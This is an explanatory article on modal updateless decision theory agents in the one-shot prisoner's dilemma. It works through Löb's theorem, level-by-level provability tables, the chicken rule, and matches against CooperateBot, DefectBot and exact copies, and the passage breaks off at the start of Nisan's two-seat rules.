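# Modal updateless agents in the prisoner's dilemma: exact copies, near-copies, FairBot and PrudentBot

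## What game is being played, and what does provability have to do with it?

A modal updateless agent is an idealised computer program that chooses its move in a game according to which sentences of the form "if I do this, that outcome follows" have a mathematical proof. "Modal" refers to provability logic, a branch of modal logic whose operator means "it is provable that" instead of "it is necessary that". "Updateless" refers to updateless decision theory, which proposes that an agent follow the policy that looks best in advance instead of deciding again after each observation. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a natural test for such an agent because standard game theory recommends mutual defection, although both players would do better if they both cooperated. The agent's opponent may be an exact copy, a close variant or a program that follows a different rule, and in each case the outcome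 depends on what can be proved in arithmetic about the two programs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each independently choose to cooperate or defect. "One-shot" means they play once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the opponent's second.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
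| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates while the other defects gets 0, the worst result in the table, and game theorists say the defector has exploited the cooperator. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) uses the same payoffs and lists three arguments for defection. The first is that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. The second is that defection is the cautious choice, since it guarantees at least 1 while cooperation may yield 0. The third, which Howard finds most powerful, is that defection dominates cooperation, yielding one unit more whatever the opponent does.

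Anatol Rapoport put forward an opposing argument in 1966. If both players are completely rational and know everything about the situation, he argued, they will reason alike and reach the same answer. The only possible results are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is the better of the two. Douglas Hofstadter later named this line of thought "superrationality". Its weakness is that it doesn't establish how alike the players must be, since two people who closely resemble each other may still choose differently at the last step.

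### Programs that read each other's source code

Howard made the argument precise by replacing the people with programs. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns either cooperate or defect, and the table gives the payoffs. The idea of letting players inspect each other came from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who imagined players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. Resemblance between players is then a relation between the programs' source code or between their behaviour, and one can ask exactly which relation supports cooperation.

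CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever their input. CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Howard wrote a version of CliqueBot in BASIC, called MIRROR, and noted just before publication that R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. The names used here come from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

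Howard's program can recognise an exact copy of itself without storing its whole text, which would require a copy inside the copy, and so on. It stores only its first half, in quotation marks, as its second half. To test an opponent, it checks that the opponent's text is the stored passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. Any text that passes is identical to the program's own. Programmers call this technique quining. Its counterpart in logic is the diagonal lemma, which produces sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves. Every agent that reasons about its own behaviour uses one or the other.

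CliqueBot does well among its copies. Howard imagines a tournament with five DefectBots and five CliqueBots in which each program plays every other program once. Each DefectBot faces nine opponents that all defect, so it scores 9 points. Each CliqueBot scores 2 points against each of its four copies and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) credits Moshe Tennenholtz with the corresponding equilibrium result, published in 2004. If both players submit CliqueBot, each scores 2, and neither can gain by switching, because CliqueBot defects against any program with a different text, which then scores at most 1. No program can exploit CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with its exact copies, which cooperate back.

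Howard answers the objection that two players with the same program are really one individual and so aren't playing a proper game. A program could look only at the subroutine its opponent uses for the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperate if that subroutine matches its own. Two such programs might differ in every other respect. This is a good reply, but if most of the text can vary without harm, then identical text was never what made cooperation sensible.

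Matching source code is a fragile basis for cooperation. Howard observes that adding a few blank spaces to a line of his program, and altering the stored copy to match, gives a new program that recognises its own copies but defects against the original. Barasz and colleagues make the same point about encodings. To compare source codes as numbers, a program needs a Gödel numbering, a scheme for turning each text into a number, and many schemes would work equally well. Two CliqueBots written with different numberings defect against each other and get 1 each, although the same reasoning went into both. A designer could add a list of acceptable opponents, after checking that each would cooperate with the amended program. But the designer would have to anticipate every partner, and the program still couldn't determine whether an opponent not on the list is worth cooperating with.

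### Why proof takes the place of simulation

Instead of comparing source code, an agent can run its opponent to see what it does. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but fails when the opponent uses the same method. If X runs Y on X's source code, Y runs X on Y's source code, that copy of X runs another copy of Y, and so on, so neither program ever produces an output.

Howard considers a time limit as a solution. A program on a fast computer could then predict the move of a program on a slow one and play the same move, which gives the slow program good reason to cooperate. Alternatively, a program could simulate its opponent for N steps and defect if the simulation hasn't finished by then. But there is always a larger N, so the programs form an endless hierarchy in which each can predict only those below it. Two programs at the same level still cannot predict each other by running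 each other, and these are the cases where Rapoport's argument was supposed to apply.

A proof can do better here because it does not require running any program. One can often establish what a program returns by reasoning about its code, just as one can show that the sum of two odd numbers is even without trying every pair. One can even reason about the opponent's own search for proofs without repeating that search. But a program that searches for a proof will run forever if none exists, and so will never make the move it was supposed to make in that case. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, therefore let their agents consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a given statement is provable in a given formal system. No computer could contain such an oracle, but they defend it as a conceptual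 simplification because their methods have counterparts for programs that search only through proofs up to some length.

The formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. PA can express statements about programs and proofs because a Gödel numbering encodes both as numbers. A stands for the arithmetic sentence "the agent cooperates" and B for "the opponent cooperates", where the agent and the opponent are two particular programs. The negations ¬A and ¬B mean defection. The programs' actual moves depend on which of these sentences are true of the ordinary natural numbers, which logicians call the standard model.

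□X means "X is provable in PA". This is itself a statement about numbers, so PA can prove things about it, and expressions such as □□X ("PA proves that PA proves X") make sense. On the usual assumption that PA's axioms are true, everything it proves is true, but it does not prove every truth. The most important truth it cannot prove is its own consistency, written ¬□⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent gives PA+1, adding the axiom that PA+1 is consistent gives PA+2, and PA+n continues the series, with each system proving more than the one before.

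DefectBot shows why these stronger systems matter in a game. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that it has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including "DefectBot cooperates", and PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that PA has no such proof. Barasz and colleagues call this distinction essential, and it recurs wherever one program's move depends on another program's failure to find a proof.

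### Löb's theorem and self-referential equations

Suppose a program cooperates if and only if PA proves that it cooperates (A ↔ □A). Both outcomes seem consistent with this definition, since the program could cooperate because there is a proof of A or defect because there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the question to Leon Henkin, who asked in 1952 what follows about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. M. H. Löb answered it in 1955.

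Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

The sentence □X → X means "if PA proves X, then X is true". It holds for every X, but PA can prove it only for those X that PA also proves. To see why, suppose PA proved □X → X but did not prove X. Then PA with ¬X as an extra axiom would be a consistent system. From ¬X and □X → X, this system derives ¬□X, that is, "PA does not prove X". PA can verify that ¬□X is equivalent to the consistency of PA with ¬X added. The system would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

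For the program with A ↔ □A, PA proves □A → A directly from the program's definition. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves A, so the program cooperates. The same argument rules out mutual defection between programs that look for proofs of each other's cooperation. FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, relies on this argument.

Two programs that reason about each other always produce equations like this one, in which the sentence to be evaluated appears on both sides. Some such equations are useless because every sentence satisfies them, as with A ↔ A, or none does, as with A ↔ ¬A. The fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, rules out both problems for any equation A ↔ F(A) in which every occurrence of A on the right stands inside a □. Some sentence satisfies such an equation, and any two sentences that do are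 provably equivalent, meaning that PA proves they have the same truth value. The theorem extends to systems of several equations, including a pair A ↔ F(A, B) and B ↔ G(A, B), with one equation for each player.

The theorem belongs to provability logic, abbreviated GL after Gödel and Löb. GL has the ordinary rules of propositional logic, the rule that if X is a theorem, so is □X, and two axioms about □. By the first, if PA proves X → Y and proves X, it proves Y. The second is Löb's theorem in symbols, □(□X → X) → □X. GL lacks □X → X, for the reason just given. A mechanical procedure decides whether any formula is a theorem of GL, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If a program's move depends only on formulas of this kind about what players do, the move can therefore be calculated exactly. CliqueBot is not such a program, because its move depends on the exact text of the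 opponent's code, which no formula about the opponent's actions captures.

### Evaluating a match level by level

The calculation can be done by hand. Picture a chain of levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give each sentence a truth value at every level. Connectives such as "not", "and" and "if ... then" work within a level in the usual way. The box looks downwards:

□X is true at level n when X is true at every level below n.

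Nothing lies below level 0, so every sentence that begins with □ is true there, even □⊥. PA cannot rule out that it is inconsistent and proves everything, and level 0 represents this possibility. At level 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at level 0. Level 1 represents the possibility that PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and each further level puts the inconsistency one step higher in the series.

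The table below shows the values of □A and A under the equation A ↔ □A. In each row, we first work out □A from the rows above, then use the equation to find A.

| Level | □A | A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | true | true |
| 2 | true | true |

A is true at every level, which agrees with Löb's theorem. A second program cooperates exactly if PA does not prove that it cooperates, so A ↔ ¬□A. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of mathematics and decision theory, works through both examples.

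| Level | □A | A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |

At level 0, □A is true because there are no lower levels, so A is false. At levels 1 and 2, □A is false because A is false at level 0, so A is true.

In such a table, the column for a sentence shows which theories prove it. If the sentence is true at every level, PA proves it. If it is true from level n upwards, PA+n proves it. The value the column settles on is the sentence's actual truth value, which determines what the program does. For the program with A ↔ ¬□A, the column for A is false at level 0 and true afterwards, so the program cooperates, and PA+1 proves that it does but PA does not. The column for ¬□⊥ is the same, so A, which is Gödel's original unprovable sentence, is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

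The tables also show why the fixed-point theorem requires every A on the right-hand side to be inside a □. The value of A at each level then depends only on lower levels, so each row of the table is determined by the rows above it. Without the box, A ↔ A would allow either value in every row, and A ↔ ¬A would allow neither.

A table does not have to continue indefinitely. Once a box is false it stays false, because the level that made it false is below all later levels. Each box can therefore change only once, from true to false. If two successive rows agree in every column, including those for the boxes, all later rows will be the same, because the first of the two rows turned no box false and an identical row cannot do so either. An equation with one box settles by level 1, a pair of equations with two boxes by level 2, and so on.

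Some programs check whether PA+1 proves a statement. "PA+1 proves X" is written as □(¬□⊥ → X), because a proof in PA+1 is a proof in PA that takes PA's consistency as a premise. At level 0 that premise is false, so the conditional is true whatever X is. "PA+1 proves X" is therefore true at level n when X is true at every level from 1 to n − 1. For PA+2, X's truth at levels 0 and 1 doesn't matter.

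With two players, the procedure is the same, but the table has a column for each sentence and each box. In this example, the agent is FairBot, so A ↔ □B, and the opponent cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that the agent cooperates, so B ↔ ¬□A.

| Level | □B | □A | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |
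| 3 | false | false | false | true |

At level 1, □B is false because the opponent's sentence B was false at level 0, so A is false too. A was true at level 0, so □A is still true at level 1 and B is still false. At level 2, □A is false because A was false at level 1, so B becomes true. Row 3 repeats row 2, so the table can stop. The agent defects and the opponent cooperates, for payoffs of 3 and 0 respectively. Arbital's *Modal combat* solves the same match by substituting one equation into the other and gets a formula for B that simplifies to ¬□□⊥. It mistakenly labels that formula false. The formula is true from level 2 upwards, and the false sentence is A.

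## How does a modal updateless agent choose its move?

FairBot asks only whether PA proves that its opponent cooperates. A modal updateless agent asks what follows from its own possible moves, and it does so in a fixed order:

1. Start with the best outcome.
2. Go through the actions one by one. If PA proves "if the agent takes this action, this outcome follows", take that action and stop.
3. If no action passes, move to the next-best outcome and go through the actions again.
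4. If no action passes for any outcome, take a default action.

This is Benja Fallenstein's formulation, in which the default is the first action on the agent's list. The agent is usually called modal UDT, short for modal updateless decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, it has two versions. The cooperate-first version tests cooperation before defection for each outcome and cooperates by default, and the defect-first version does the reverse.

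### From an oracle program to a modal formula

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes the original version, in which a policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The agent judges each policy by supposing that its algorithm always follows that policy.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the problem description includes the opponent's program. The agent observes nothing further before it moves, so a policy is just an action, and being updateless makes little difference. The theory still affects how the agent evaluates an action. The agent supposes that its algorithm returns "cooperate" and derives the consequences, including those for any other program whose behaviour depends on that fact. The dominance argument for defection instead holds the opponent's move fixed.

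Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov turned the idea into a specific program. The agent in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) has the source code of its "universe", a program that contains the agent and computes its payoff. If the formal system proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes that action at once. Otherwise, for each action, it searches for a payoff that provably follows from taking that action. If it finds one for every action, it takes the action with the highest payoff. If not, it stops without choosing.

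Slepnev tried this agent on Newcomb's problem. One box holds 1,000. A second holds 1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The system proves from the universe's code that taking only the second box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes only the second.

In 2014 Slepnev moved the agent into provability logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (listed on the AI Alignment Forum under his user name, cousin_it, and dated 2017). The modal agent collects every provable implication from an action to an outcome and takes the action that leads to the best outcome. If it finds no such implication, it picks an arbitrary action, so it always acts. Fallenstein's search, which works from the best outcome down, selects the same action because the first implication it finds is the best one available.

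Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to turn such a program into a formula. The agent's code gives an equation for the sentence "the agent takes this action". Every action or outcome mentioned on the right-hand side is inside a □, because the agent cannot run the universe that contains it and has to reason about that universe through proofs. The universe can run the agent and use the result, so its equation can mention the agent's action outside a □. By the fixed-point theorem, these equations determine the agent's move.

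### Eight tests for the prisoner's dilemma

Four outcomes and two actions give eight implications to test. The table lists them in cooperate-first order, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". The defect-first version swaps the two rows within each outcome.

| Outcome | Agent's payoff | Action | Implication | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent defects, opponent cooperates | 3 | Cooperate | A → (¬A ∧ B) | □¬A |
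| | | Defect | ¬A → (¬A ∧ B) | □(A ∨ B) |
| Both cooperate | 2 | Cooperate | A → (A ∧ B) | □(A → B) |
| | | Defect | ¬A → (A ∧ B) | □A |
| Both defect | 1 | Cooperate | A → (¬A ∧ ¬B) | □¬A |
| | | Defect | ¬A → (¬A ∧ ¬B) | □(B → A) |
| Agent cooperates, opponent defects | 0 | Cooperate | A → (A ∧ ¬B) | □(A → ¬B) |
| | | Defect | ¬A → (A ∧ ¬B) | □A |

In half of the rows, the outcome already includes the agent's action, so the simplified form leaves it out. "If the agent cooperates, both cooperate" means "if the agent cooperates, so does the opponent", or A → B. Similarly, cooperating for the worst outcome gives A → ¬B. Defecting for the best outcome gives ¬A → B, which is false only when A and B are both false, so it is equivalent to A ∨ B. Defecting for mutual defection gives ¬A → ¬B, which is equivalent to its contrapositive, B → A.

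In the remaining rows, the action contradicts the outcome. An agent that defects cannot reach mutual cooperation, so ¬A → (A ∧ B) is true only if the agent cooperates, and the test reduces to A. Testing defection for the worst outcome also gives A, because that outcome requires cooperation. The best outcome and mutual defection both require defection, so testing cooperation for either one gives ¬A. *A primer on provability logic* gives a rule that lets provably equivalent formulas replace each other inside the box, so these replacements are valid there too.

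The agent uses the numbers in the payoff column only to rank the outcomes, so raising the reward for exploiting the opponent from 3 to 300 would not change any of the tests. The opponent's payoffs matter only insofar as the opponent's own program takes them into account.

Each test also looks for a proof that an action leads to one exact outcome. PA easily proves that defection yields at least 1, but no test uses that fact. This explains the strange test near the bottom of the table, in which the agent cooperates because cooperation provably leads to the worst outcome. An agent that reaches this test has failed to prove which of two possible outcomes defection would bring, so it takes the action whose outcome it can prove. A cautious agent would look for guaranteed minimum payoffs instead.

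### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

The agent tests whether an action leads to an outcome that contradicts it in order to guard against a weakness in using logical implication to answer "what if" questions. "If X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so once PA proves that the agent will not take some action, it also proves that the action would lead to a payoff of zero, a million, or anything else. Such a proof is spurious because it doesn't show how the payoff depends on the action.

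Benson-Tilsen illustrates the danger with an agent that can choose between a payoff of 5 and a payoff of 10. The agent looks for a provable payoff for each option and, for the second option, tries 0 before 10. Let X be the sentence "the agent takes the 5". PA proves that the second option pays 10 if taken, so it can prove "taking the second option yields 0" only by proving X, that the agent won't take it. If PA proves X, the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5; otherwise it finds the true payoff and takes the 10. The agent's move therefore satisfies X ↔ □X.

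Löb's theorem applies to this equation and makes X provable, so the agent takes the 5. Every statement it relied on is true, including "if the agent takes the second option, it gets 0", which holds because the agent never takes that option. The argument depends on the search trying 0 first, because then any proof that rules out the second option also makes the agent reject it.

Nesov's remedy, the first step of the 2011 program, was to have the agent take any action that the system proves it will not take. He recalled in a comment on Slepnev's post that he had worked out the rule in April of that year as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It became known as playing chicken with the universe. If the system proved that the agent doesn't take an action, the agent would take it, making the proved statement false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, and without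 one there are no spurious implications. In Newcomb's problem, the system cannot prove that taking one box yields 42. Since it also proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000, it would then prove that the agent does not take one box, and the agent would take one box.

Modal UDT has no separate step to guard against spurious proofs, because searching from the best outcome down has the same effect. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action. Then PA also proves that taking this action implies the best outcome, since a disproved statement implies anything, and so the search ends in the first round. If this action is the first to pass, the agent takes it and PA has proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, another action must have passed earlier, and the agent gets the best outcome by taking that one. Spurious proofs can therefore exist only when the agent gets the best outcome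 anyway.

In the choice between 5 and 10, modal UDT first looks for an action that provably implies a payoff of 10. If it tests the 5 first, it takes the 5 if and only if PA proves that it doesn't. If X stands for "the agent takes the 5", then X ↔ □¬X. At level 0, □¬X is true, so X is true. From level 1 onwards, □¬X is false, so X is false and the agent takes the 10.

Benson-Tilsen proves a converse for agents that try possible payoffs in a known order. For each action, such an agent finds either the true payoff or the payoff it tried first, because any proof of a wrong payoff rules the action out and so makes the first one provable too. Only an order that starts every search at the highest possible payoff guarantees the best action whatever the true payoffs are. Benson-Tilsen still finds the remedy unattractive. The agent protects its decision by undermining its knowledge of itself, and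 an agent able to edit its own code might not keep the rule. In some problems, the method also gives odd answers about actions not taken. The implicit rule nevertheless appears to be as good a safeguard as the explicit one. According to *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, the theorem that modal UDT can do as well as possible on a certain class of problems should hold for both.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperate-first agent first tests □¬A and cooperates if PA proves that the agent defects. PA therefore never proves that the agent defects. PA also never proves that the agent cooperates, because a proof of A would also prove A ∨ B, so the next test would pass and the agent would defect. The agent's move is thus undecidable in PA against every opponent.

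The defect-first agent begins by checking □(A ∨ B), that is, whether PA proves A ∨ B, so PA never proves that the agent cooperates. PA can prove that the agent defects, but only if it also proves A ∨ B. Together, ¬A and A ∨ B imply that the opponent cooperates, so the agent gets 3 points.

Three of the eight tests never affect the agent's move. Both □A tests come after □(A ∨ B), which passes whenever □A would, and the second □¬A test repeats the first. The other five reduce to one equation for each version.

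Cooperate-first: A ↔ □¬A ∨ (¬□(A ∨ B) ∧ (□(A → B) ∨ ¬□(B → A)))

Defect-first: A ↔ ¬□(A ∨ B) ∧ (□(A → B) ∨ (¬□(B → A) ∧ □(A → ¬B)))

The cooperate-first equation omits □(A → ¬B) because the agent cooperates whether or not that test passes. The defect-first equation omits □¬A because a proof of ¬A is also a proof of A → B, which makes the agent cooperate anyway.

These equations have both the agent's own move and the opponent's on the right-hand side, while FairBot's has only the opponent's. Barasz and colleagues prove that if every mention of the agent's own move is inside a box, there is an equivalent formula that doesn't mention it. Modal UDT therefore belongs to the same family of programs as FairBot, and the level-by-level method applies to it unchanged.

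### Matches against CooperateBot and DefectBot

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that working out such matches by hand is laborious and error-prone. It cites a 2026 project by Berns that formalised the agents of Barasz and colleagues in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. But CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore the agent, so each match against them can be worked out in a few rows.

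Against CooperateBot, B is true at every level. The cooperate-first agent needs only its first two tests.

| Level | □¬A | □(A ∨ B) | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | true | false |

At level 0 every box is true, so the agent passes its first test and cooperates. That makes □¬A false at level 1. The next test passes there because B alone makes A ∨ B true everywhere, so the agent defects at level 1 and at every higher level.

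The defect-first agent first checks □(A ∨ B), which is true at every level, so it defects at every level and PA proves that it does. PA therefore also proves spurious implications about the results of cooperating, but the agent has already stopped searching. Both versions score 3.

FairBot, by contrast, cooperates with CooperateBot and scores 2. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect, because an opponent whose move doesn't depend on any prediction of the agent's move gives the agent no reason to cooperate. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. This is formally a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends to reward the virus for not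 mutating.

Against DefectBot, B is false at every level. The table for the cooperate-first agent lists its tests in the order the agent applies them.

| Level | □¬A | □(A ∨ B) | □(A → B) | □(B → A) | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | false | false | true | false |

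The agent again cooperates at level 0. At level 1 it defects because A ∨ B was true at level 0, which looks like a proof that defection brings the best outcome. At level 2 this apparent proof fails because both players defected at level 1. The agent cannot expect mutual cooperation either, because A → B was false at level 0. It then checks □(B → A), which holds because B is never true, so it expects mutual defection and defects.

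The defect-first agent takes one level longer to settle.

| Level | □(A ∨ B) | □¬A | □(A → B) | □(B → A) | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | false | false | true | false |

Here the agent defects at level 0, which makes □¬A true at level 1, and the chicken rule then makes it cooperate. At level 2, both □¬A and □(A → B) fail because the agent cooperated with a defector at level 1. □(B → A) again determines the move, and the agent defects. Both versions score 1, the maximum possible against DefectBot, and neither uses its default action.

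The two versions do differ in how strong a system is needed to prove what they do. PA+1 proves that the cooperate-first agent defects against DefectBot, but proving this for the defect-first agent takes PA+2, because that agent still cooperates at level 1. An opponent that searches in PA+1 for a proof that the agent defects against DefectBot will therefore find one only for the cooperate-first version.

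## Does it cooperate with an exact copy of itself?

Both versions of modal UDT cooperate with an exact copy of themselves, and each player scores 2. The agent runs the same search that makes it defect against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but here the search ends in cooperation because PA proves that the two copies make the same move. Unlike CliqueBot, modal UDT has no instruction to cooperate with copies.

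The copy has the same code, including the same search order and proof system, but it plays from the other seat. Its best outcome is the one in which it defects and the agent cooperates, so A and B trade places in its equation. For the cooperate-first version, the two equations are:

A ↔ □¬A ∨ (¬□(A ∨ B) ∧ (□(A → B) ∨ ¬□(B → A)))

B ↔ □¬B ∨ (¬□(B ∨ A) ∧ (□(B → A) ∨ ¬□(A → B)))

### Why PA proves that the copies match

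Swapping A and B turns each equation into the other, so if (A, B) solves the pair of equations, (B, A) does too. By the fixed-point theorem, the corresponding sentences of any two solutions are provably equivalent. The first sentence is A in one solution and B in the other, so PA proves A ↔ B.

Löb's theorem gives a more direct proof. If PA proves A ↔ B, then A and B are interchangeable inside every box, so corresponding boxes in the agent's and the copy's equations have the same truth value. A and B occur only inside boxes, so the right-hand sides of the two equations then agree, and A ↔ B is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □(A ↔ B) → (A ↔ B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ↔ B.

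Checking level by level also shows that the two players make the same move. At level 0 every box is true for both players, so their moves match. The boxes at level 1 depend only on level 0, so the moves match there too, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. All three arguments also work for the defect-first version. They require the two players' equations to be mirror images, so they don't apply if the copies search in different orders or use different proof systems.

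Knowing that the moves match does not tell us what they are. Two DefectBots also make the same move, and they score 1 each.

### What each version of the search finds

Since A ↔ B is provable, A can replace B inside any box. This simplifies the tests that matter.

| Implication | Test in general | Test against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent cooperates, it gets 3 | □¬A | □¬A |
| If the agent defects, it gets 3 | □(A ∨ B) | □A |
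| If the agent cooperates, it gets 2 | □(A → B) | Always passes |
| If the agent defects, it gets 1 | □(B → A) | Always passes |

Against an exact copy, the test for mutual cooperation, □(A → B), always succeeds, so the agent defects only if an earlier test makes it defect. The only earlier tests are □¬A, which makes the agent cooperate, and □A, which makes it defect. The cooperate-first version applies □¬A before □A, so its equation is A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A.

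| Level | □¬A | □A | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | true |

At level 0 the agent passes the test □¬A and cooperates, as it does against every opponent. At level 1, □A is still true because A was true at level 0. It looks as if PA has proved that the copy will cooperate even if the agent defects, so the agent defects. That makes □A false at level 2. Both early tests now fail, so the agent reaches the test for mutual cooperation and cooperates. Row 3 repeats row 2, so the actual program cooperates.

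The defect-first version tests □A before □¬A. If □A fails, the agent cooperates whether or not □¬A passes, so the equation simplifies to A ↔ ¬□A.

| Level | □A | □¬A | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | true |

This agent defects at level 0 and cooperates from level 1 upwards. At level 1 the chicken rule makes it cooperate, because □¬A is true there. From level 2 onwards it cooperates because cooperation provably leads to mutual cooperation. Neither version ever uses its default action.

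PA doesn't prove that either version cooperates with its copy, just as it doesn't for any other opponent. For the defect-first version, A is false only at level 0, so PA+1 proves that the agent cooperates. Its equation is the one for Gödel's unprovable sentence, so its cooperation is equivalent to the consistency of PA. For the cooperate-first version, A is false only at level 1, so proving cooperation requires PA+2. Its cooperation is equivalent to □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥, which means "PA is inconsistent or PA+1 is consistent".

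### Why the copies do not exploit each other

Each copy prefers a payoff of 3 to one of 2, and it looks for a way to get 3 before it considers mutual cooperation. To defect in order to get 3, it needs a proof of "if I defect, you cooperate", or ¬A → B. Because A and B are provably equivalent, this is equivalent to "if I defect, I cooperate", which is true only if the agent cooperates. The agent would therefore need a proof of A. PA has no such proof, because the agent would respond to it by defecting, which would make A false.

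A proof that the copy cooperates whatever the agent does would prove B, and so A again. PA can therefore prove that the moves match, but not what they are. If PA could prove that the copy cooperates, the agent would defect to exploit this, and so would the copy.

The proof of A ↔ B corresponds to the first step of Rapoport's argument, that the players will reason alike, and testing for 2 before 1 to the second, his choice between the two remaining results. PA also proves that defecting leads to mutual defection, but the agent acts before testing for that. Unlike the dominance argument, the search never holds the copy's move fixed.

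A different treatment of "what if" questions can easily bring the dominance argument back, as a proposal in the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows. To avoid spurious proofs without the chicken rule, a commenter suggested supposing that each agent has a small, independent probability p of being replaced by a program that acts at random. Every action then has some chance of happening, so the agent can calculate the expected payoff given each one. Another commenter replied that this works as intended only if the copies' random variables are correlated, which isn't very realistic in a prisoner's dilemma.

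Suppose each copy is independently replaced with probability p, that both cooperate unless replaced, and that a replacement cooperates half the time. The agent then defects only if it has been replaced, and the copy still cooperates with probability 1 − p/2. With the payoffs used here, the agent's expected payoff is 3(1 − p/2) + p/2 = 3 − p given defection and 2(1 − p/2) = 2 − p given cooperation. Defection is better by exactly 1, however small p is, so agents that compare these figures would not go on cooperating.

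### One function called twice, or two functions with the same code?

Slepnev's 2011 post claims that its solution to Newcomb's problem "transfers easily" to the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, but doesn't write out the proof. In the simplest version, the universe program calls the agent's function once for each player and looks up the payoff. From this code alone, the formal system proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. The chicken rule prevents it from proving any other payoff for either action, just as in Newcomb's problem, so the agent compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

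One can object that this universe assumes the answer, because a single function supplies both moves and the game is just a choice between payoffs of 2 and 1. Even causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best causal effects and normally defects in the prisoner's dilemma, would cooperate here, since the agent directly controls both moves. A proper model needs a second function with the same code but a different name. A causal reasoner treats that function's output as something it cannot affect, and defects.

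Two functions with the same code can return different moves if their inputs differ. Each player needs its seat as an input to identify which payoff is its own. If a program that cooperates in seat 0 and defects in seat 1 plays an exact copy of itself, the copy in seat 1 exploits the one in seat 0. Modal UDT avoids this because it uses the seat only to determine which payoff to rank, so changing seats just swaps A and B in its equation.

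The comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* raise the same issue for Newcomb's problem. One commenter notes that the agent and the predictor's model of it are different but identical routines, and that no proof goes through unless one can verify that they are the same. The commenter says that being able to verify this amounts to making them one subroutine. Treating them as one subroutine does give the same move. If B is A by definition, the agent's equation reduces to the same two formulas as before, A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A or A ↔ ¬□A, and the agent cooperates. But the equivalence comes from a different place in each model. In the translation that *From halting oracles to modal logic* describes, the agent's move may appear outside a box in the definition of the universe, so a universe that calls one function twice includes B ↔ A by definition. With two functions, the other player's move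 appears only inside boxes in each player's equation, and A ↔ B has to be derived from the two equations. The derivation above therefore answers the objection.

The agent also doesn't need to be told which program is its copy. According to another comment on the 2011 post, the agent does not receive the universe's code divided into itself and everything else. If someone scrambles the universe into a different program, and the formal system proves the two programs equivalent, the agent can still derive what each action leads to. Similarly, Abram Demski writes in a comment on cousin_it's modal version that the agent needs only the logical consequences of its possible actions, so it treats any program provably equivalent to its own as a copy. The condition is still demanding, because the equivalence has to follow from the code as a whole.

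### Nisan's proofs for two seats

Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, gives a proof that keeps the players separate. The agent is a formula of arithmetic with two inputs, one that encodes the world and one that says which seat the agent occupies. In a game against itself, the same formula appears with two different seat numbers. Call the resulting moves A₀ and A₁. Nothing in the definition says that they are equal. The agent follows these rules:

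1. If PA proves that the agent cooperates, it defects.
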